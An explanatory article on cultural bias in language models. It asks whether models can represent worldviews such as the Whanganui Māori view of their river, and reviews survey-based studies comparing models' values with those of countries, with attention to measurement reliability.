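# Cultural bias in language models, and whether they can represent worldviews absent from their training data

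## What does it mean for a language model to represent a worldview?

Cultural bias in language models is a tendency to produce answers that fit some cultures' values, habits and assumptions better than others'. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers set the weights by having the program predict an enormous amount of existing text, most of it from the web, and the people who wrote that text are not an even sample of humanity. Researchers have tried to measure the resulting bias. A harder question is whether a model can take up a worldview that is rare in or missing from the text it learned from. A worldview here means a person's or a culture's values, usual ways of describing things, and beliefs about what kinds of things exist.

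The Māori people of the Whanganui River in New Zealand regard it as an ancestor, and the country's law has treated it as a legal person since 2017. A language model might state both facts when asked, yet treat every river as a source of water and power when nobody mentions Māori. Whether such a model represents the Whanganui view depends on what "represent" means and on how the model acquired any views it expresses.

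### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with random weights and assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example "The cat is on the", after which a good model puts a high probability on "mat". An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. It minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. Billions of such steps produce a base model, which will continue a recipe or a court judgment in the right style but has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

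The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the kinds of text used in training. Many companies keep theirs private. The Allen Institute for AI published all the data for its model Olmo 3, and *SwaFlow* (2026) lists the pretraining mix as 76% general web pages, about 14% scientific PDFs, 7% computer code, and a remainder that is mostly mathematics and research papers. English Wikipedia accounts for 0.04%. This breakdown doesn't show whose views the web pages express, which is what matters for culture.

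Frequencies matter because the average of −log p is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies in the text. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one passage in a thousand about rivers comes from a writer inside the Whanganui tradition, and that 90% of those passages describe the river as a relative, compared with 1% of all other passages about rivers. A perfectly trained base model given no hint about the writer will then describe a river as a relative about 1.1% of the time. If the prompt says the writer is a Whanganui elder, the figure rises to 90%. The model has learned the view as well as the text allows, but a user who never asks for it would almost never see it, and would never see it if the software always picks the most likely continuation.

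Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In a typical sequence, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better, and finally is trained on tasks that reward good results. In a widespread variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further training. All of these methods change the model's weights. The output then no longer follows the frequencies in the original training data, because it shifts towards the preferences of the people who wrote the examples and ranked the answers.

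Base training and post-training are not fully distinct. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into a middle stage of base training, so a "base model" may already have some of an assistant's habits. This makes it harder to find out where a bias came from by comparing a model before and after post-training.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a model's default answer (its answer when the prompt names no culture, role or worldview) comes from one character and is weak evidence about what the model could produce in another role.

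### Knowledge, values, framing and ontology

Studies of cultural bias often run four things together, and the river shows how far apart they can be.

A model has knowledge of the Whanganui view if it gets the checkable facts right. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, for instance, the river is a legal person named Te Awa Tupua. An office of two people acts for it, one nominated by the river's iwi (tribes) and the other by the Crown. A model can get all of this right without holding the view, just as an atheist can correctly explain the doctrine of the Trinity.

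Values concern what matters, and how much. A model that ranks the health of a river above the income from a dam expresses a value that many Whanganui people hold. But an angler who thinks of rivers as fish habitat may hold it too. Giving the same answers on a values questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of sharing a worldview.

A framing is a way of describing something that emphasises some features and questions and leaves others out. The Act contains at least two. Section 12 recognises the river as an "indivisible and living whole". In section 69 the Crown acknowledges the river's value "as a resource" for gravel extraction and electricity generation. A reader who starts from section 69 will naturally ask how much gravel can be extracted and at what price. In Inside Climate News' *'I Am the River'*, Ned Tapa, a Māori guardian of the river, draws a related contrast between ownership,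 which makes the Earth a commodity that one can sell tomorrow, and guardianship, which is a duty to look after it. People can switch framings easily. The same person can talk about a river's flow rate and then its beauty without changing their mind about what a river is.

An ontology is a view of what kinds of things exist and how they are related, including what a river is. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) reports on researchers who want work on AI bias to cover ontology as well as values. In *Te Awa Tupua, Indigenous Law and Decolonisation* (2022), Rāwiri, a descendant of Whanganui Iwi, gives a partial account of the ontology behind the Te Awa Tupua Act. In this account, everything in and around the river, including people, exists first of all as *mouri*, sacred life energy. Each being has its own consciousness, there is no distinction between animate and inanimate life,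 and people are the river's junior kin.

We need new questions to tell whether a model reasons from this ontology or only knows that somebody holds it. Suppose a power company offers to make up for damming one river by restoring another of the same length. If rivers are resources or habitats, the offer may be fair. Rāwiri's account points towards refusal, because each river has its own mouri and no two rivers are the same, just as no two people are. A model that recites the word "ancestor" and then recommends the swap knows about the ontology but isn't reasoning from it. Millière and Buckner recall Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, in which a machine passes for intelligent by looking up answers that its makers stored in advance. Similarly, a model may well have stored the stock answer about the Whanganui River, but it is less likely to have stored the answer to a question that nobody has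 asked before.

The river's legal history also shows how an ontology can be lost when it is translated into another's terms. Whanganui Iwi fought over the river in the courts and a royal commission between 1938 and 1962. The Crown now acknowledges in the Act that they had to frame their case in English law as a claim to own the riverbed, although they were claiming the river as a whole. Legal personhood comes closer, but a legal person, which can also be a company, is not the same as an ancestor. Gerrard Albert, who led the negotiations for the iwi, says in New Zealand Geographic's *Whanganui River the first to get the legal status of a person* that they needed something that would approximate an ancestor in law, and in the NZ Herald he calls the status a legal fiction.

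Simon (2026) is much harsher in *The limits of legal personhood*, arguing that the Act translates Māori cosmology into forms that suit Western law and that the river can act only through state-approved human proxies. Tapa is more satisfied and puts the success of the claim at about 85%. On either view, a model that answers "a legal person" when asked what the river is to its people has given the Act's translation, and a tester should not score it as the original cosmology.

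### Five levels of access

Whether a model can take up a worldview depends on how much help it gets. It may use the worldview by default, when asked, after the prompt explains it, only after further training, or not at all.

One test for default access is to ask what a council should consider before it diverts a river's headwaters to generate electricity, without naming any people or place, since even naming the Whanganui would give a hint. (The Whanganui lost headwaters to such a scheme.) An answer would show default access if it treated the river as a living relation to whom people have duties, and did so throughout the reasoning rather than only in a closing sentence about "Indigenous perspectives." A single answer is weak evidence, so the tester needs to try many wordings and count how often such answers appear, which makes default access a matter of degree. How often they should appear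 is a separate and contested question, since few people would want every question about the Rhine answered from a Whanganui worldview.

A model could fail that test completely and still express the view when asked. To test for this second level, the tester asks what the river is to Whanganui Māori, or tells the model to answer as a Whanganui elder, and supplies no other information. A correct description shows that the knowledge is available. To show that the ontology is available too, the model's answers would also have to stay consistent with it on problems like the swapped rivers, without returning to cost-benefit reasoning after two paragraphs. The difference between these first two levels matters to users because only those who already know of a view can ask for it.

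If a bare request fails, the tester can add an explanation to the prompt, such as ten pages of Rāwiri's article, and ask questions that those pages do not answer. Success would be a case of in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in the prompt without any change to its weights. However, Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that early experiments with worked examples in prompts left open whether the examples taught the model a new task or helped it recognise one from its training. The same doubt applies to the river, which newspapers around the world have covered since 2017. One remedy is to describe an invented people with a different account of their river. If the model's answers follow the details of that account, the model is using the prompt rather than recalling what it learned about the real river in training.

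Further training comes next, and it changes the model's weights. A developer might train the model on a large body of writing from inside the tradition and then test it on questions held back from that writing. To show that the worldview was available *only* after training, testers must first find that the model fails with every good explanation they can devise. Otherwise, the training may only have made the model do by default what it could already do on request, which is a useful but different finding. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks ways of changing a model's behaviour by effort and effect, and places steering between prompting and training. In steering, researchers alter the model's internal state as it runs without changing its weights. If steering alone brought out the Whanganui view, that would suggest that the model already contained it in some form.

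No observation can establish the last level directly, because a failure might always mean that nobody has found the right prompt or training text. Repeated failure by different teams with different models would lend it some support, and so would a theoretical argument that success is impossible. Philosophers have made such arguments about conceptual schemes, the systems of concepts through which people organise experience.

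A model might also fail to represent a worldview at all in a way that tests of this sort cannot detect. Rāwiri writes that the philosophy of the river extends beyond abstract thought to spiritual and physical relationships with the river. A model could draw every inference a Whanganui elder would and still have no such relationship. Whether it would then represent the worldview, or only the part that can be put into sentences, depends partly on what a worldview is.

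### Rare, never combined, or absent

People who doubt that a model can take up an unfamiliar worldview often say that the worldview lies outside the training distribution. That phrase can describe at least three situations, and the model's chances of taking up the worldview differ between them.

The worldview may be present in the training data but rare. This is probably true of the Whanganui view in its public form, since the Act, the press coverage and a few scholarly articles are all in English and online. A tiny share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text. English Wikipedia is only 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, but that is about 2.7 billion tokens. A single long article of 30,000 tokens would be about one part in 200 million. A model can in principle learn a rare worldview, but one would expect it to draw on that worldview poorly by default and better when asked, and to make more mistakes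 the thinner the coverage.

In other cases, all the parts of a worldview appear in the training data, but never together. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives an exact definition for this case, under the term "compositionally out-of-distribution".

A combination of concepts fits the definition if it never appears in the training data but each of its concepts appears there in the same position in another combination. For example, the training data may include texts about rivers as ancestors and texts about how insurers price flood risk, but none about pricing flood insurance for people who regard the river beside them as an ancestor. Whether a model can answer a question about this depends on compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine familiar elements correctly.

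To represent a worldview, a model must also have the right meanings for the concepts that make it up. If it combines "river" with "ancestor" in the everyday English sense of a dead human forebear, the result is a metaphor, whereas Rāwiri describes the river as a living senior relative.

Finally, the worldview may be wholly absent from the training data. Rāwiri notes that Whanganui Iwi have written very little about their legal philosophy, and that *kaiponu*, the practice of keeping specialist knowledge within the iwi and its kin groups, restricts her own account. Tapa says that his people seldom tell some of their stories outside their tribal areas, partly because outsiders turn them into "once upon a time" tales. If nobody wrote the knowledge down, a model could at best reconstruct some of it from neighbouring traditions, and nobody outside the iwi could check the result. An explanation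 in the prompt or further training might supply the rest, but only if the holders of the knowledge chose to share it, and they may have good reasons to refuse.

In practice it is hard to tell which of these situations applies. Millière and Buckner call it near-impossible to rule out that a given pattern occurs somewhere in the training text of a very large model. *OODBench* (2026) makes a similar point about models that handle both images and text, noting that the boundary between inside and outside the distribution is ill-defined when the training data come from the open web. Researchers who want a clean test therefore often build a small, controlled training set. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, uses a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, so any misspelt word is certain to be new to it. This is an excellent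 control, but a misspelt word is a far simpler kind of novelty than an unfamiliar ontology, and results about one may not carry over to the other.

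## Whose values do models express when they answer human surveys?

A model's default answers are the easiest part of its behavior to test, and most researchers test them with questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. Suppose a model answers that abortion is usually justifiable and that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. Those answers are common in some countries and rare in others, so a researcher can calculate which populations the model resembles most. This method tests values but reveals little about ontology, such as what a river is, because the questions are about matters like divorce, trust and religion.

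The usual human baseline is the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used the answers of 94,278 people in 65 national samples from the survey's seventh wave. Interviewers questioned adults for that wave between 2017 and early 2022, mostly face to face in their homes. The European Values Study includes the same value questions for Europeans, and researchers often pool data from the two surveys.

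### Giving a survey to a model

Researchers first pick survey questions that a model can sensibly answer. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) kept 101 questions from the World Values Survey and dropped others, such as those about the respondent's own health or neighbourhood.

Researchers also have to choose how to word the prompt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) began with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", then gave the question and its scale and told the model to reply with only a number. This opening makes the reply partly the model's guess about what people in general think. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presented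 the questions as the pollsters wrote them, without asking the model to imagine being a respondent.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, because the software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Atari and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 answers to every question. Tao and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt and set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. At that setting, the software almost always picks the most probable token. Durmus and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to each answer option instead of sampling answers.

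Some models refuse to answer. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) could not get Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, so they had to leave the model out of their comparison with countries. Refusals are unlikely to be random, since models refuse most often on the questions that divide cultures most.

Finally, the researcher compares the model's answers with people's, usually one country at a time. They can compare average answers, the distribution of answers to each question, or the pattern across questions, such as whether the model's answers rank acts from least to most justifiable in the same order as people's answers in that country. These comparisons can give different results for the same model.

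### The cultural map

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map reduces a country's values to a point on a chart, using ten items from the surveys. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indexes built from several answers, one measuring "post-materialist" priorities and the other autonomy.

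Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses. They first standardised each item, subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale would not outweigh a four-point one. They then applied principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of the ten items that varies most from person to person, then for a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A rotation of the two makes each easier to interpret. Two numbers, PC1 and PC2, then stand in for ten answers, and a fixed formula turns them into map coordinates:

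x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional values to secular ones, which place less importance on religion, authority and the traditional family. A country's position is the average of its people's positions. To place a model, researchers standardise its answers with the human averages and apply the same weights they use for human answers. They measure bias as the straight-line distance from the model to a country.

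Anyone who gave the average answer to every question would land at (0.38, −0.01), near the middle of the map. An accurate guess about "an average human being" should therefore land near the middle too. If a model's answers land far from it, either the guess was inaccurate or the answers represent someone else.

The map's two components account for 39% of the variation in the ten items, so it leaves out most of the differences between people. Two populations can have the same position on the map while disagreeing about several questions. With so few items, one unusual answer can also move a model a long way.

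### Comparing whole distributions

Average answers can hide disagreement within a country. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that always answers 5 will seem to match it well. Durmus and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each answer with the shares of people in a country who chose it. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, averaged over all the questions.

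*CultureBank* (2024), a later project that reuses the measure, gives the formula. Call the model's distribution P and the country's Q, and let M be the midpoint between them, found by averaging the two probabilities for each option. Then

distance = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) )

where D(P‖M) is the sum, over the options, of p × log(p/m). With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common.

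If a model gives 90% to "yes" on a yes/no question and a country splits 60/40, the midpoint M is 75/25. D(P‖M) is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.105, and the same sum for the country is about 0.078. Their average is 0.091. The distance is the square root of that, 0.302, so the similarity is about 0.70. For a country that splits 30/70, the midpoint is 60/40, the distance rises to 0.544, and the similarity falls to about 0.46.

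A model scores lower on this measure if it puts too much probability on one answer, even when most people chose that answer. If it put 99% on "yes", its similarity to the 60/40 country would drop to about 0.55, while a model that split 50/50 would score 0.91. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested was often very confident. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of people in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose the economy. The model is closest to the Americans here, but far more one-sided. A high similarity to a country therefore doesn't mean that the model's answers could be mistaken for those of a sample of its people.

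### What the first studies found

The first large comparisons covered models that companies have since replaced. Atari and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with World Values Survey responses on 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

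For each nation, they then calculated how strongly the model's answers correlated with the average human answers. Across the 49 nations for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, this similarity fell as the distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. They called this a WEIRD bias, after the acronym for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic societies. Wealth predicted similarity to the model at least as well as cultural distance did, with a correlation of 0.85 for income per person (on a logarithmic scale). Rich countries tend to be culturally closer to the United States anyway, so these correlations cannot show which matters more. On two of the less important dimensions of variation in the data, the model was an outlier from every human population, including Western ones.

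Atari and colleagues also gave the model a task that does not ask about values. People see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two that belong together. Pairing hair with beard groups them by category, which is more common in WEIRD societies, while pairing hair with shampoo groups them by relationship. Across twenty such triads, the model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This makes it less likely that the survey results came only from the model learning polite answers to political questions.

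Durmus and colleagues studied one assistant model built by their employer, Anthropic. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers more like Russians' than Americans'. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and North Americans had supplied most of the human feedback. Either or both could explain these results.

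Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units away) and farthest from Jordan (4.10). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden (0.24) and also farthest from Jordan (5.14). All five models leaned towards self-expression, but only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o leaned towards secular values. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional. Naming a country in the prompt brought the models closer to most countries, but that tests what a model can do on request rather than what it does by default.

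Calling these answers "American" is imprecise. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States sits closer to the survival end of the map than Australia and the Nordic countries do. A model whose nearest neighbours are Finland and Sweden is therefore even further from most of the world than the United States is. On this map, it gives the answers of a small, rich and unusually liberal part of humanity.

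### Newer models share a direction more than a position

Studies of later models, including Chinese and European ones, mostly find the same lean towards self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map exercise with twelve models and could place ten of them. All ten fell in the self-expression half, but they were far apart:

| Model | Maker's country | Survival to self-expression (x) | Traditional to secular (y) |
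|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3 Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

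Four of the ten models are on the traditional side, consistent with what Tao and colleagues found among OpenAI's models. The secular lean therefore has many exceptions. Models from the same family do not necessarily cluster. The 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are 4.8 units apart, about twice the distance between GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of these models are small enough to run on a personal computer. Their exact coordinates are not very reliable, since changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units.

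Larger models look much more alike when the test has more questions. Wedgwood and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B with speakers of seven languages. On a scale from 0 (the model's answer matches the human distribution) to 1 (it is as far away as possible), the models' default answers in English averaged between 0.31 and 0.36. The Chinese model, Qwen3, scored almost the same as Claude.

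These results are compatible. Averaging over 101 questions smooths out odd answers that can greatly shift a model's position on a map built from ten. Two models can also be equally far from Egyptians while disagreeing with each other, so similar distances from people do not establish that the models share values.

Country averages also don't show which people within a country a model resembles. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial model set-ups, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model every question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. To score how closely a person and a model agreed on a question, they divided the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted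 the result from one. If the person chose 2 on a five-point scale and the model chose 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated Europeans, and to those of people in the more Western countries. Country alone explained about as much of the variation between individuals as fifteen social characteristics combined, and using both explained considerably more. A well-paid graduate in a western European capital may therefore find the default answers familiar while a less educated person in the same country does not, and comparing only countries would miss this difference.

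Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that always picks the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer, so cautious answers alone can raise a score. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents Europeans better.

### Does it matter where a model was made?

If models absorb the values of the companies that build them, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people than American models do. One reason to expect this is that the Chinese government requires the country's models to embed socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two questionnaires. One had 36 statements about morality, such as that children should learn loyalty to their country. The other, part of the World Values Survey, asks how justifiable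 19 acts are, from divorce to terrorism.

They compared each model with thousands of individual Chinese and American respondents. They first standardised every person's and every model's ratings, because some people give higher ratings overall than others. They then calculated a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated.

Chinese and American models both answered the two questionnaires more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, the models' average similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than to American respondents. This gap was only slightly smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American models (about 0.315). On the morality questionnaire, the model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

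This is the best evidence on the question so far, but it has two weaknesses. The World Values Survey comparison excluded five models, including GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, because they refused some items every time. The morality questionnaire covered all twenty models but doesn't distinguish well between Americans and Chinese people. The average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Even so, the models' ratings leaned towards Americans more strongly than the Chinese average did, and the World Values Survey items, which do separate the two populations, show the same lean.

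Other comparisons also find little sign that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries. The model closest to the United States was DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese company, while the American models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. This is hard to reconcile with the map by Tao and colleagues, on which the countries nearest to GPT-4 included Australia and New Zealand. The discrepancy suggests that the country a model most resembles depends heavily on the questionnaire. In the European Social Survey results, DeepSeek's two models scored between OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the French company Mistral had one model near the top and another at the bottom.

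*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It tested models on debate motions such as "Developed countries should reduce the working year", which the American models agreed with and the Chinese models disagreed with. The answers fitted the two countries' scores in the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scheme. For example, the Chinese models were more accepting of hierarchy and favoured restraint over indulgence.

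But this comparison used two models per country and prompted each group in its own language, so either the language or the models' country of origin could have produced the difference. Haslett and colleagues separated the two influences by giving their twenty models the questionnaires in both English and Chinese, and found that each had only a slight effect.

Debating motions may still reveal differences that ratings of divorce or euthanasia miss. Current evidence suggests that a model's country of origin can shift its answers a little, but that Chinese models still don't answer like typical Chinese respondents.

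### Advice on personal dilemmas

People are more likely to ask an assistant whether they should get divorced than to ask it to rate the justifiability of divorce from 1 to 10. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas that end with "What should I do?", on subjects such as arranged marriage, an eldest child's wish to move abroad, and disagreement with a manager. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers to these dilemmas for users from ten countries. The prompts were in either English or the user's own language, and only some named the user's country.

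Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (collectivist, favouring family and community) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the user's country, taken from a related World Values Survey question and converted to the same scale. For example, India's survey score is 2.08 on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage. Advice rated 3.9 would give a gap of +1.82, meaning it is more individualist than India's survey score.

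The average gap was +0.76. It was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85, and was +0.82 for India. It also varied greatly by subject. The models' advice on women's careers and arranged marriage was far more individualist than the survey answers, but their advice on challenging a manager was slightly more deferential (−0.26), so the label "individualist" fits them only roughly.

These results point in the same direction as the questionnaire studies, which is useful because the test resembles ordinary use. The size of the gap is less certain. It is calculated by subtracting a survey average from a rating of advice, and a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on the other. The comparison also uses attitudes to divorce as a proxy for attitudes to arranged marriage, though the two are different subjects. Germany's gap was +0.68, not far below India's, which would be odd if the gap measured only a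 Western slant. The two models that did the rating agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575.

Japan was the exception. Its survey score was the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States. But all three models gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than the score predicted, with an average gap of −0.43. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models having learned an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented. But the Japanese score is based partly on acceptance of divorce and low religiosity, and a person can be secular without being individualist.

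Uniform advice could also produce a reversal without any stereotype. If a model gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice, the gap would be largest in Nigeria, which had the lowest survey score, and negative in Japan, which had the highest. The models' advice was not entirely uniform, since it became more collectivist when the user named a country. A better test of the stereotype would compare the advice given to users from different countries. Japanese respondents were more individualist than Germans in the survey, so if a model tells a Japanese user to defer to the family and a German user with the same dilemma to follow their own wishes, its advice reverses the survey's ordering of the two countries.

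## How reliable are survey measurements of a model's values?

GPT-4o is 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on the cultural map. How useful these distances are depends on how much they would change if someone repeated the test with slightly different wording. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, and valid if it measures what its users claim it measures.

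A measurement has to be reliable before it can be valid. If a model rates the justifiability of abortion at 9 out of 10 under one wording and at 3 under another that means the same thing, neither number can represent the model's view of abortion. But reliability is not enough, because a model that always picks the last option gives repeatable answers that don't reflect any view of abortion.

A similar problem occurs with personality tests. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a questionnaire in which some statements count towards a trait and others count against it. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. People who agree more with the first kind of statement tend to agree less with the second, with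 a correlation of −0.82. Across models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other.

If ρ is this correlation, (1 + ρ)/2 is the share of the stable differences between respondents that comes from a habit of choosing high or low numbers rather than from the trait. For neuroticism, this share is 9% for people and 84% for models. The habit was weaker in the most capable models but did not disappear.

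Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, so their percentages may not hold for cultural values. But the same problem applies to cultural surveys, because a model that tends to choose high numbers will look permissive about every act on the World Values Survey's justifiability list unless researchers standardise its ratings, as Haslett and colleagues did.

A preference for the middle of the scale can also inflate a model's measured similarity to people. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM (2025)* found that the answers models gave for different countries clustered near the midpoint. This makes the models look more similar to any country whose average answers are also near the midpoint.

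### Noise and the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how reliable the cultural map's ten questions are when researchers put them to models. They first asked each of their twelve models every question ten times in the same words, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. They then asked every question in 30 wordings, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or a world citizen. For each model and question they calculated

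noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) / spread between models

All three quantities are standard deviations. Seed noise is the variation across the ten seeds, prompt noise is the variation across the 30 wordings, and the spread is the variation in the twelve models' average answers to that question. A ratio of noise to spread above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

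Three of the 120 model-question pairs have no ratio because of refusals. Among the other 117, the ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) and above 2 for 14. Larger models were not consistently more reliable. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, GPT-4o mini on two, and the small Qwen2.5 3B on none. The question about abortion was the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38.

The count of 49 depends partly on how one combines the two kinds of noise. Suppose a model has seed noise of 0.3 and prompt noise of 0.9 on a question where the spread between models is 1.0. Adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, and the pair fails. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add, so the combined noise is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or about 0.95, and the pair passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper bound. The sum is at most √2 (about 1.41) times the other figure, so any pair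 with a summed ratio above 1.41 fails under both methods, including the 14 above 2.

Other features of the study make the noise look too small. Anthropic's software does not let researchers set a seed, so the study counted Claude Sonnet 4.6's seed noise as zero on every question. The model's true ratios may be higher.

The ratio describes a single round of questions. Averaging over many wordings would reduce the random part of the noise, but it would not remove an effect that most of the wordings share. For example, both the friendly and the combative tone tended to push models further towards self-expression and secular values. Mistral 7B was the model that moved 2.4 map units with tone alone, while Qwen2.5 3B never moved by more than 0.11.

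The ratio also measures only whether researchers can tell the models apart, not whether the models differ from a given country. Suppose all twelve models rate the justifiability of homosexuality between 8 and 10, with too much noise to rank them. The ratio would be well above 1, yet every model would still be far from a country that averages 2.

A low ratio can also mislead. The homosexuality question had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because four models gave the maximum rating of 10 every time. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 rewordings differently from the first wording.

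Refusals are harder to deal with than noise, because repeating the question does not produce the missing answer. Like Llama 3.1 8B, AceGPT 7B is missing from the map. This model, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride. When Nguyen and Ahmad used the scale's midpoint in place of that answer, as an illustration, AceGPT landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby.

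Rewording a question to get around refusals can make the answers less reliable. AceGPT sometimes refused to answer how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. That made the question the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, the ratio fell to 0.95.

### Changing the form of the question

A model's survey answers can depend on how the options are presented. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. It reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

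They also tested whether a few values predict the rest. They grouped 65 countries with similar scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. With only a few, the groups matched the original ones little better than chance, both in human survey data and in models' answers. A model that resembles Swedes on individualism may therefore not resemble them on other values.

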